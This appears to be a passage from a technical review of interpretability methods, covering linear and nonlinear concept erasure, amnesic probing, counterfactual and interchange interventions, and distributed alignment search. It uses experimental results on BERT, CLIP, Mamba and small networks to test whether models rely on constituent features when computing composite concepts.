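LEACE's guarantee does not cover accuracy, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Suppose the activations along one direction are −1, −1 and 2 for three pictures with wheels, and 1, 1 and −2 for three without. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but the rule "wheels if negative" is right for four of the six. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly warns about AUROC, which measures how often a probe ranks examples with the feature above those without it. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that a few outliers can shift a class average far from most of its members, which can produce cases like the wheels example.

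LEACE needs labelled examples to estimate the averages and covariances, but once fitted it can edit unlabelled inputs. In a test on BERT, it erased information about part of speech (noun, verb and so on) by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left part of speech partly readable.

### Erasing at every layer

Erasing a feature at one layer may not remove it from later layers, which can recompute it from the information that remains. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how later layers of a transformer can retrieve information that an earlier layer wrote at another position. If an experimenter edits only the input to one block, the residual stream still carries the original feature to every later block.

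Concept scrubbing, also from *LEACE*, therefore erases the feature from the input to every block (it is unrelated to causal scrubbing). The order of the steps matters, because each edit changes the activations further on:

1. Fit LEACE on the first layer's activations and apply it.
2. Run the edited activations through the first block.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit on the result, apply it, and continue to the last block.

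Fitting all the edits on the unedited network and then applying them together may leave some of the feature in place. INLP is unsuitable for scrubbing because its unintended damage builds up from layer to layer until a language model produces gibberish. Scrubbing with LEACE is practical for language models with 30 billion parameters, and LEACE's developers used it at that scale to remove part-of-speech information.

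Applying LEACE layer by layer takes a lot of storage or computing time. Storing the activations between steps took up to 500 gigabytes, and recomputing them for each layer instead makes computing time grow with the square of the number of layers. LEACE can also lengthen activations, because it measures and subtracts along different directions. In some models, repeated edits made the activations grow until the output was no longer a valid number. Blending LEACE with an ordinary projection that also erases the feature fixed this. The blend used just enough of the projection to stop the total variance from growing.

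Scrubbing has to be modified to test a composite concept such as "car", because removing "wheel" from layers that already represent "car" would damage "car" directly. It is safer to erase "wheel" from the residual stream itself at each layer where "wheel" is readable, and to stop when "car" becomes readable.

### Amnesic probing

In their amnesic probing experiments, Elazar and colleagues first checked that a linear probe could read a property from BERT's activations. They then erased the property with INLP, passed the edited activations to the rest of the model, and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

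The experiment included two controls. The random control removes the same number of directions, chosen at random, to measure the damage from losing that many directions of any kind. The selectivity control appends the correct value of the property to the edited activation and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property can explain the damage, but if it doesn't, the edit must have removed something else as well.

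The table gives the results for erasure at the last layer, which has 768 dimensions. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before the edit was 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | After random removal | After erasure | With the property restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (dependency) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
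| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Type of name | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% | 96.9% |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that the model uses the first four properties to predict words, and that this part of the model does not use phrase boundaries, although probes could detect them with 83 to 85% accuracy. The evidence is good for coarse part of speech, because erasing it lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random dimensions lowered it by about 4. The evidence is poor for grammatical role, because erasing it meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 would destroy almost all the information in the layer.

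In a harder version, BERT had to predict hidden words. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered its accuracy from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. This is plausible because knowing a hidden word's part of speech leaves only a few candidates if it is a conjunction, but thousands if it is a noun.

### Recovery in later layers

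Elazar and colleagues also erased properties at earlier layers and trained new probes on the layers that followed. With the words visible, erasing coarse part of speech at any of the first seven layers lowered the new probes' accuracy by 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for erasing it at later layers. So BERT can largely restore the property if enough layers remain after the edit, perhaps by recomputing it from the word itself.

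When the words were hidden, the pattern reversed. After erasure at the second layer, later probes reached only 33 to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common label. How well a property is recovered therefore depends on the task as well as on the number of layers left.

If the network still represents the composite "car" after "wheel" is removed at layer 3, it may have restored "wheel" by layer 5 and used it there. Refitting a wheel probe at the layers between the edit and the composite will show whether this happened.

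Recovery may also explain a result in *LEACE*, which repeated the experiment with visible words, erasing part of speech from one layer at a time. Edits before layer 8 hardly harmed word prediction, and an edit at layer 11 harmed it most. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11. But when *LEACE* repeated the test with INLP, the largest effect was at layer 6. An experimenter who relied on that run alone would have located the use of part of speech in the wrong half of the network.

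### The 2025 re-examination

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the last-layer experiment for three of the properties with all three erasure methods. INLP removed between 240 and 779 directions, and the other two methods removed between 12 and 45. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy after erasure, and the second is the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

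| Method | Grammatical role | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

INLP failed the random control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones. Mean projection and LEACE passed it for all three. They also did better on the selectivity control, where restoring the property brought accuracy to about 97% in every case, compared with 87%, 92% and 97% after INLP.

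The re-examination supports the original claim that BERT uses all three properties, but the effects are much smaller. Erasing grammatical role lowers performance by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original study, and erasing fine part of speech lowers it by 23 to 29, compared with 82. Fine part of speech now has the largest effect. Grammatical role had the largest in the original study, but most of that damage came from the number of directions removed. INLP's results also vary between runs. For fine part of speech, it removed 585 directions and passed the random control in the original study, but needed 765 and failed the control in the repetition.

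Both controls are easier to pass than they look because random directions tend to carry less of an activation's variance than directions chosen to separate classes. Removing the same number of random directions therefore tends to change the activation less. For the version with hidden words, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report the cosine similarity between the original and edited activations (1 means they point the same way). For grammatical role, it was 0.97 after random removal, 0.89 after LEACE and 0.81 after mean projection. Some of the extra harm from LEACE and mean projection could therefore come from their larger edits. A fairer control would remove random directions with the same total variance.

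The selectivity control is weak in a different way because it retrains the output layer. For fine-grained part of speech, INLP did less harm than random deletion, which suggests that much of its damage was general. Yet accuracy still rose to 92% once the model had the correct labels and a retrained output layer. Retraining the output layer without the labels would show how much of the recovery comes from retraining alone. The published figures come from single runs, although the researchers got similar results whenever they repeated one.

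### What linear erasure cannot reach

Suppose an activation has two entries, each 1 or −1, the picture contains wheels exactly when they match, and the average activation is (0, 0) both with and without wheels. By the theorem, the feature is already hidden from linear probes, so LEACE leaves the activation unchanged. But a later layer can easily check whether the entries match, because neural networks also use nonlinear operations. Even a linear probe can read the feature perfectly if it is applied only to pictures where the first entry is 1. An edit fitted on a whole dataset can therefore leave a feature readable within part of it, such as the pictures with windows.

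Real activations can still contain information about a feature after linear classifiers can no longer detect it. After INLP reduced linear classifiers of gender in word vectors to chance, a small neural network still identified gender 85% of the time. The figure was 82% after mean projection and over 90% after RLACE.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to remove this remainder in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. A kernel is a function that compares two activations as if each had been expanded into a longer list of features, such as the products of pairs of entries. In the example above, the product of the two entries is 1 with wheels and −1 without, so a linear method can erase the feature from the expanded list. Finally, they trained a network to turn the edited list back into an ordinary activation. The exact computation grows with the fourth power of the number of examples, so they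 used an approximation with 1,024 features.

Before the edit, classifiers with every kernel tested could identify gender more than 99% of the time. Afterwards, a classifier with the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged between 49% and 75% accuracy, depending on the kernel. Other nonlinear classifiers could still identify gender. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings fell to 59%, but a classifier with different settings still reached 98%. A small neural network reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser used.

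*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still describes the problem as largely open. Even checking for success is difficult. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports an edit that reduced the accuracy of neural-network probes to chance, while a kernel classifier remained about 80% accurate. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a guarantee. Its method trains one network to compress the activation into a code that is independent of the feature, and another to rebuild the activation from the code and the feature's value. The guarantee depends on achieving both the independence and the reconstruction.

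Perfect erasure would not be ideal for testing composite concepts, because removing every trace of a constituent lowers performance on the composite to its floor however the network computes it. Linear erasure leaves other traces in place, so it can test whether the network depends on the encoding that a linear probe finds. If the composite survives, the network may still be using a nonlinear encoding of the same constituent.

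## Changing a feature's value instead of removing it

Erasure, like zero ablation, can give later layers an activation that no real input would produce. A counterfactual edit avoids much of this problem by changing the feature to a different value, such as from "oval" to "rectangle".

### Erased states that match no input

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, make this argument about grammar. In "The boy with the keys [blank] the door", BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock", and the right choice depends on "boy" being singular. Changing the feature to plural has an obvious counterpart in English, which is the same sentence with "boys". Erasing it has none, because a noun has to be one or the other. ("Sheep" comes close, but few nouns are like it.)

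Canby and colleagues suspect that erasure did worse than counterfactual edits in their tests, even when both relied on the same classifiers, because it leaves an activation that is neither singular nor plural. The probes that scored the edits were trained only on singular and plural nouns, so they had no basis for classifying such an activation. BERT's later layers have the same problem and may process it as singular, as plural or as something in between, and the experimenter doesn't control which.

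Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested the concept-erasure method LEACE on only one of the three datasets in *LIBERTy*, their benchmark for methods that estimate how much a concept affects a language model's answers. In that dataset, the model diagnoses diseases, and a symptom can be absent. The other two involve concepts such as gender and occupation, which can change from one value to another but can't be absent, so Toker and colleagues consider erasure ill-defined there.

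LEACE moves patients with and without a headache to the same intermediate value, just as it turned wheel values of 1 and −1 into 0 in the earlier example, so it doesn't make a symptom absent either. It also removes the information that a patient has no headache. This may help explain LEACE's poor results in the benchmark. Toker and colleagues generated new versions of each text with a concept changed and recorded how the model's answer shifted. When they compared the effects of two such changes, LEACE's estimates put them in the right order only 46% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

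### Responding to a feature and needing it

The argument against relying on counterfactual edits is that they show only that the composite responds to a feature, not that the network needs the feature to compute it. Suppose a network stores wheels and windows as 1 if present and −1 if absent, and outputs "car" when 2 × wheels + windows is above zero. Suppose also that wheels and windows always occur together in the pictures. Changing wheels from 1 to −1 makes the sum negative, so the network stops outputting "car". Removing wheels by setting it to 0 changes no outputs, because windows alone gives the sum the same sign.

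| Picture | Unedited | Wheels erased (set to 0) | Wheels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels and windows | 3, car | 1, car | −1, not car |
| Neither | −3, not car | −1, not car | 1, car |

Changing the wheel value reverses every answer, but erasing it reverses none, because the windows are enough to produce the same answers. The first result shows that the network uses wheels and gives them more weight than windows, and the second shows that it doesn't need them on these pictures, so both tests are necessary.

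"Necessary" can mean two different things here. Setting wheels to "absent" tests whether the network needs wheels to be present before it outputs "car", while erasing wheels tests whether it needs any information about them. The floor calculated earlier applies only to erasing, because a network with false information can do worse than one with none. In the table, changing the wheel value lowers accuracy to zero.

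### Changing the value with a probe

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues introduced AlterRep in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021). It adapts INLP to change the value of a yes/no feature.

1. Run INLP on the layer's activations to get a set of probe directions w₁, w₂ and so on, each of length 1.
2. Split the activation into its components along these directions and a remainder, r, which is what INLP would have left.
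3. Give every component the sign that the probes associate with the desired value, multiply it by a strength α, and add the remainder back.

The two possible results are

h⁺ = r + α(|h·w₁|w₁ + |h·w₂|w₂ + …)

h⁻ = r − α(|h·w₁|w₁ + |h·w₂|w₂ + …)

In the first example of a projection, the activation (3, 4) has a component of (3.5, 3.5) along the direction (1, 1) and a remainder of (−0.5, 0.5). AlterRep with α = 1 gives (−4, −3), the mirror image of the original across the probe's boundary. With α = 4, the setting in the main experiments, it gives (−14.5, −13.5), so a counterfactual edit can also push an activation well outside its normal range. Because the edit scales the existing component, an activation close to the boundary hardly moves.

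Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to test whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses. In "The skater the officers love [blank] happy", the missing verb is outside the clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". A verb inside the clause would agree with "officers". The correct verb form is therefore a composite of the verb's position relative to the clause and the number of the relevant noun. The researchers edited the activation at the blank along eight directions to make it encode either "inside" or "outside". To avoid changing number by accident, they had fitted these directions on past-tense sentences, where most verbs have the same form in the singular and plural.

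The edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. Encoding "inside" raised the probability of the wrong verb from about 8% by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7 of 12. Encoding "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the probability of error fell by up to 16 points. Edits along random directions didn't show this pattern. Probes could decode clause boundaries at every layer, so this is another case where information can be decoded from layers that don't use it.

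The best control was a set of sentences where the edit should make no difference. When both nouns are plural, the verb is plural whether it is inside or outside the clause, and the edits had no significant effect on these sentences. General damage to the activation would probably have affected them too. Still, 14 points is far from a complete reversal. If BERT relied entirely on the encoding that the probes found, and the edit had fully changed it, the wrong verb should have become more likely than the correct one in most sentences. Either BERT has other ways of finding the subject or the edit missed part of the encoding. Ravfogel and colleagues advise caution about negative results because their edits are linear and BERT's layers are not.

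Gradient-based edits can also use nonlinear probes. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, start with a trained probe and keep its weights fixed. They then calculate how the probe's error, measured against the desired value, would change with each number in the activation, and adjust the activation slightly to reduce it:

h ← h − η∇L(f(h), y′)

Here f is the probe, y′ is the desired value, L is the error and η is the step size. They repeat this until the error has not improved for 5,000 steps, then run the rest of the network on the result. This works like ordinary training, except that the activation changes instead of the weights.

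The method can change complicated properties, such as the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. "The woman saw the boy and the dog [blank] falling" has two valid readings. If the woman saw both of them falling, the missing word is "were", and if the dog's fall is a separate event, it is "was". Tucker and colleagues edited BERT's activations towards one structure or the other. Because both readings are valid, the edited activation is less likely to represent something impossible. They found evidence that standard BERT uses this structure to predict missing words, but a version trained to answer questions did not appear to use it.

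That negative result is hard to interpret, because a gradient only changes the parts of the activation that the probe uses. Suppose two entries store the same feature, but the probe uses only the first and the network uses only the second. The edit will then change the probe's prediction but not the network's output. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) proposes randomly hiding some entries from the probe during training so that it can't depend on a single copy of the feature. A gradient through the probe should then change all the copies.

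### Taking the value from another input

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies part of the activation from the source run into the base run. This doesn't require a probe. Huang and Chang's swaps between images with different numbers of shapes were interchange interventions.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds x and y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, copying the value at that location from the source run into the base run should change the answer from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location stored only x, the answer would be 9. If it stored the complete sum, the answer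 would be 15, and if the network ignored it, the answer would still be 6. Erasing the location would show only that the network needs something stored there, without showing what that value represents.

The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network and interventions on the two have matching effects. In symbols,

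τ(N with part P set to p, on input x) = A with variable V set to τ(p), on input τ(x)

where N is the network, A is the algorithm and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's values. Editing the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating first and making the corresponding change in the algorithm. In practice the match is rarely perfect, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that the theory also covers concept erasure and causal scrubbing.

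This framework suits claims about composite concepts well. For example, the claim that a network computes "row of ovals" from "oval" and "row" describes a small algorithm with two intermediate variables, and we can use it to predict the result of every possible swap. Replacing "oval" with "rectangle" should remove the composite if the shapes are in a row and change nothing if they are in a ring.

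### Distributed alignment search

Copying whole neurons has the same drawback as overwriting them, because one neuron may carry several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with a tiny network that computes "A and B". Its two neurons are mixtures of the inputs:

n₁ = 0.94A − 0.34B

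n₂ = 0.34A + 0.94B

The output is "true" if n₁ + n₂ is above 1.8. Let the base input be A = 0, B = 1, and the source input be A = 1, B = 1. If the first neuron stood for A, copying its value from the source into the base should make the output true. But the neurons would then be 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the output stays false. The weights rotate (A, B) by 20 degrees. Rotating the activation back gives two coordinates that equal A and B, and swapping the first of these gives the correct output every time.

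Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

1. State an algorithm with intermediate variables, and choose a layer and a number of coordinates for each variable.
2. Pick a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm would answer if one variable took its value from the source.
3. Rotate both activations, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotate back and run the rest of the network.
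4. Adjust the rotation so that the network's answer moves towards the algorithm's answer, and repeat with other pairs.

With a single direction w of length 1, the edit is h′ = h + ((s − h)·w)w, where h is the activation being edited and s is the source's activation. Like a projection, this removes h's component along w, but it also puts the source's component in its place. The remaining coordinates hold everything that isn't part of the algorithm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a separate "extra" subspace for this information. In the original method, the experimenter chooses the number of coordinates to replace, while Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it.

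Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal. This task combines two equalities with a function in the XOR family. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for three possible algorithms in a network with 16 neurons per layer, using eight coordinates per variable. Chance is about 50%.

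| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| First equality only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Searching over groups of neurons without a rotation reached at most 60% for both equalities. These are accuracies on the training data, so they are probably slightly too high, but the differences are large. The network appears to compute the two equalities by layer 1 and then combine them.

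A swap can succeed even when the layer doesn't contain the variable being tested. In a second experiment, BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found coordinates at layer 9 that seemed to encode, with 100% accuracy, whether the first word implies the second. But a further rotation split these coordinates into one part for each word, and swapping the part for a single word worked 98% of the time. The layer held both words, and BERT could compute the relation between them later. The same check on the equality network gave 51%, so its equalities were not just stored copies of the objects. Anyone who finds a composite with DAS should try to split it in this way, because its constituents stored together can produce the same swap results.

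### Edits that succeed for the wrong reason

DAS searches for a direction that produces the predicted answer, but Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that it can find one the network doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for pictures with wheels and −1 for pictures without, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every picture, but later layers would output "car" if it were 1. Swapping along the direction (1, 1), with a picture without wheels, (−1, 0), as the base and one with wheels, (1, 0), as the source, gives (0, 1), and the network outputs "car". The edit has used a difference that doesn't normally affect the output to activate a pathway that no real picture activates.

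Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of such an "illusion" is too broad, because it also covers explanations most people would accept. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their edits.

An experimenter can check for this problem by swapping the whole activation between minimal pairs as well as part of it. If the partial swap has an effect but the whole swap has none, the partial swap is probably acting through a dormant pathway. In the example, swapping the whole activation gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. Editing the residual stream instead of the hidden neurons inside a block also helps. A transformer block typically has four times as many hidden neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so changes along at least three quarters of the independent directions among those neurons can't affect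 the block's output.

DAS uses a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible map is allowed, almost any algorithm is an abstraction of almost any network that solves the same task. The proof mainly assumes that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every possible output. A complicated enough map can then identify both inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and produce an activation that leads to that output, so the map does the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

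Their experiments show that this can happen. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With nonlinear maps, a simple algorithm for this task matched language models perfectly, even when the models' weights were random. On the equality task, nonlinear maps also removed the drop in accuracy after layer 1. So the drop in the table may mean that later layers no longer contain the separate equalities, or only that a rotation can't isolate them.

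Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But they measured accuracy on inputs not used to train the maps, so memorisation does not fully explain the results. Linear maps were a more reliable test. For the largest language model, with 410 million weights, they came close to a perfect match only after full training, improving roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task.

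That is a good reason to prefer linear maps, though they can have the same problem. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that DAS could also control random networks if the hidden layer was far larger than the input. The simplest safeguard is to repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the edits work there too, their success is not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

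### A worked case: same or different

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, combined several of these edits to study how vision transformers judge whether two objects are the same. The objects came in 16 shapes and 16 colours, giving 256 combinations. In the first task, an image contained two objects, and the answer was "same" only if both shape and colour matched, so "same" is a composite of two comparisons. In the second, an image contained two pairs of objects, and the answer was "same" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. This answer is a composite of two same-or-different judgements, as in the equality network.

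The main model was a 12-layer vision transformer pretrained on 400 million captioned images using a method called CLIP. After further training on 6,400 images per task, it scored 99.3% on new images in the first task and 98.3% in the second. It also scored 93.9% on realistic scenes with two objects on a table, without any training on them.

#### Two stages of attention

Attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, and each head sets how much every position takes from every other. Lepori and colleagues measured whether the heads at an object's patches attended mostly to the same object or to other parts of the image. Up to about layer 5, most heads attended within the object, with a peak at layer 3. Attention to the other object in the pair peaked at layer 6 in the first task and layer 5 in the second. In the second task, attention between the two pairs peaked after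 that. In later layers, most of the attention went to background patches, which the model may use as storage.

We would expect this order if the model first works out each object's shape and colour and then compares them. But the order doesn't prove that the comparison uses those features, and neither does the order in which probes succeed, so the researchers then edited the features.

#### Editing shape and colour

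They used DAS on the residual stream to find separate sets of directions for shape and colour. To test colour, they took an image of two objects that differed only in colour and gave one of them the colour of an object in a source image, so that the two matched. If the edit worked, the model would change its answer from "different" to "same". The correct answer for the source image was also "different", so the edit couldn't succeed by copying the source's answer. They tested shape in the same way, and also made edits that turned "same" into "different".

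Both kinds of edit worked well in the early layers, changing one feature without disturbing the other. From layer 5 onwards, accuracy was at chance or below in the first task but stayed around 50% in the second, perhaps because the design allowed some edits to succeed by transferring the final answer. When the researchers copied from the wrong object in the source image as a control, the edits worked no better than chance.

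The loss of effect at layer 5 fits the attention results and is what serial wiring predicts. Once the objects have exchanged information, it is too late to change the colour stored at one of them.

#### Injecting new values

The model might have memorised which of the 256 objects match, instead of comparing their features. To test this, Lepori and colleagues replaced the colour or shape values of both objects with vectors that matched no real colour or shape. If the model compares features, it should answer "same" when the two vectors are identical and "different" when they are not.

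| New vectors | Result |
|---|---|
| Sum of two real values | Worked best |
| Average of two real values | Worked somewhat |
| Each number drawn from its normal range | Limited success |
| Random numbers unrelated to the model's values | Failed |

The edits worked best at layers 2 and 3. The success with sums suggests that the model compares features instead of looking up memorised objects, but can do so only when the values resemble those it normally handles. The failure with random numbers also illustrates the argument about erased states. The model failed to treat two identical random vectors as equal, so a composite can fail after an edit just because the new value is too unusual.

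#### Editing the intermediate judgements

The second task made it possible to edit the composite itself. The researchers trained linear probes to read whether each pair was "same" or "different". From layer 5 on, the probes were almost always right. Each probe provided one direction for "same" and one for "different", and adding the "different" direction to a matching pair should reverse the model's final answer. (Researchers had earlier used this kind of edit on models that play the board game Othello.)

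At layer 5 the edit worked reliably, regardless of the objects' shapes and colours. It failed in deeper layers, although the probes remained accurate. Adding the direction that agreed with the existing judgement had little effect, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result. The model therefore seems to compute shape and colour, then an abstract judgement for each pair, and then the final answer. The experiment also worked on a DINOv2 model, but much less well on three others, which were trained on far fewer images.

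#### Repairing the stages

Finally, Lepori and colleagues trained new models from random weights, with each shape appearing in only two colours. For some models, an extra training objective rewarded storing shape and colour separately at layer 3. For others, the extra objective rewarded attention first within objects, then within pairs and, in the second task, between pairs.

| Task | Extra objective | Test accuracy | Accuracy on new shape–colour combinations |
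|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Two objects | Separate features | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Two objects | Staged attention | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Two pairs | None | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Two pairs | Separate features | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Two pairs | Staged attention | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Two pairs | Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either objective was enough for the first task, but the second task needed both. The researchers conclude that a model can fail at either stage, and that complex comparisons require both stages intact.

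This part of the study comes closest to testing necessity, but it concerns what a model needs in order to learn the task rather than what a trained model needs to perform it. The finding about learning applies only to models that start from random weights. Two of the pretrained models, DINO and MAE, showed no clear division into stages, and edits to their intermediate judgements mostly failed. They still scored 87.7% and 93.4% on the second task, so there must be other ways to solve it.

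The study also reports that models with more separable shape and colour features generalised better. However, it measured separability by how often the edits produced the right answer, and a model that is bad at the task will often give the wrong answer after an edit too. This may explain part of the correlation.

The edits to shape, colour and the intermediate judgements show that the model's answer responds to these features and that no other route overrides them when they change, but not how well the model would do without the information. To test that, an experimenter could erase colour from the CLIP model at layer 3, where the counterfactual edits worked, and look only at pairs with the same shape. The right answer then depends entirely on colour, so a model with no colour information would score about 50%. If accuracy stayed well above that, the model would have to be getting colour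 from somewhere else.

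## Checking what the edit removed

Erasing colour from the CLIP model would be informative only if the edit removed colour and left everything else unchanged. The same is true of any ablation test, so researchers need to check the edit before interpreting its effect on the composite concept.

1. Make sure that the probe and the edit use the same activation.
2. Compare the variance along the deleted direction with the variance along random directions.
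3. Train a new probe for the constituent feature on the edited activations.
4. Do this again at each later layer, up to the one where the composite appears.
5. Test whether other features are still readable.
6. Repeat the experiment with random directions that match the deleted ones in number or, better, in variance.

### The right activation and the right direction

Standard software makes it easy to use different activations for the two steps by mistake, and it gives no warning. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, compared transformers with Mamba, a design that carries a running summary along the sequence instead of using attention. A Mamba block returns its own output separately from the residual stream, which doesn't yet include that output, so anyone who probes the stream is working one block too early. The error is 31% of the activation's length in the middle of the network and over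 90% at either end. In Pythia, a family of transformer language models, the last activation in the standard list has already gone through a final normalization, so it isn't the vector that an edit to the last block changes.

In an earlier version of Jiang's analysis, which had this flaw, deleting the probe's direction did little harm at any layer of a pretrained Mamba. After the correction, the same deletion at layer 19 removed 46% of the model's above-chance accuracy on a bracket-counting task.

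The variance check is needed because researchers often standardize activations before training a probe, dividing each entry by its standard deviation. They then divide the probe's weights by the same standard deviations to get a direction in the original activation, which gives large weights to entries that barely vary. Suppose two uncorrelated entries have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the probe weights them equally after standardizing. The weights for the original activation are then (0.1, 10), which is almost parallel to the second entry. The variance along that direction is 0.02, compared with an average of 50 for a random direction. Deleting the probe's direction therefore has almost no effect, whether or not the network uses the feature.

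Most of the probe directions in Jiang's experiments carried tens of times as much variance as a random direction. For the pretrained Mamba on one task, however, the ratio of the two variances averaged 1.0. Deleting that probe direction removed 0.02% of the model's accuracy above chance, while deleting a larger set of directions removed 89%. Jiang therefore disregards any single-direction result where the ratio is below three.

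### Refitting the probe

Jiang trained small networks on three tasks that require a running answer at every position in a sequence:

- Parity: is the number of 1s so far odd or even?
- S3: three objects start in a fixed order, and each symbol either swaps two of them or rotates all three. Which of the six possible orders are they in now?
- Dyck-2: in a sequence with two types of bracket, how many brackets are currently open? (The maximum is ten.)

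The networks were transformers, two versions of Mamba, and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. Each had four layers and 128 numbers per activation. Training each design four times on each task produced 60 networks.

In each network, Jiang trained a linear probe for the running answer, deleted the probe's direction and trained a new probe on the result. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. For example, it stayed at 1.000 for a transformer counting brackets and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for a Mamba computing parity. A probe for a task with K possible answers has K − 1 independent directions, and new probes still recovered the answer when Jiang deleted all of them.

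Suppose a network stores a feature y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first entry. Setting that entry to zero gives (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second entry. If later layers use only the first entry, the network's performance collapses although the information is still there. If they use only the second, performance doesn't change, even if the network can't do the task without y. So the size of the performance drop doesn't show whether the network needs y.

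Both patterns occurred. Deleting one direction cost transformers close to a third of their performance on brackets, but no design lost more than 4.9% on parity or S3. (The paper's appendix gives drops of 19% and 32% for what appears to be the same edit on parity, and doesn't explain the difference. This affects the size of the drops but not the result of refitting.)

### Deleting more directions

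Jiang then used INLP to keep deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance, or until 100 of the 128 had been deleted. In the table, the first number is the relative drop in performance, (before − after) / (before − chance), and the second is the drop after deleting the same number of random directions. The bracket results are for 32 directions.

| Network | Parity | S3 | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
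| Transformer | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.04 | 0.83 / 0.04 |
| Mamba | 0.46 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.56 / 0.03 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.97 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.67 / 0.01 |
| LSTM | 0.97 / 0.00 | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.28 |
| GRU | 0.78 / 0.02 | 0.85 / 0.03 | 0.73 / 0.14 |

This reverses the earlier result for parity and S3. In nine of the ten cases the networks lost 0.78 to 0.98 of their performance, while random deletion reduced it by at most 0.039.

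This result is unsurprising. In eight of the ten cases, the deletion took place at the last layer, where only a normalization and a linear output layer remain, and the deleted feature was the answer itself. The experiment is therefore a good test of the method, because the correct result was almost certain in advance and the single-direction deletion did not produce it. However, it doesn't test whether a composite depends on a constituent.

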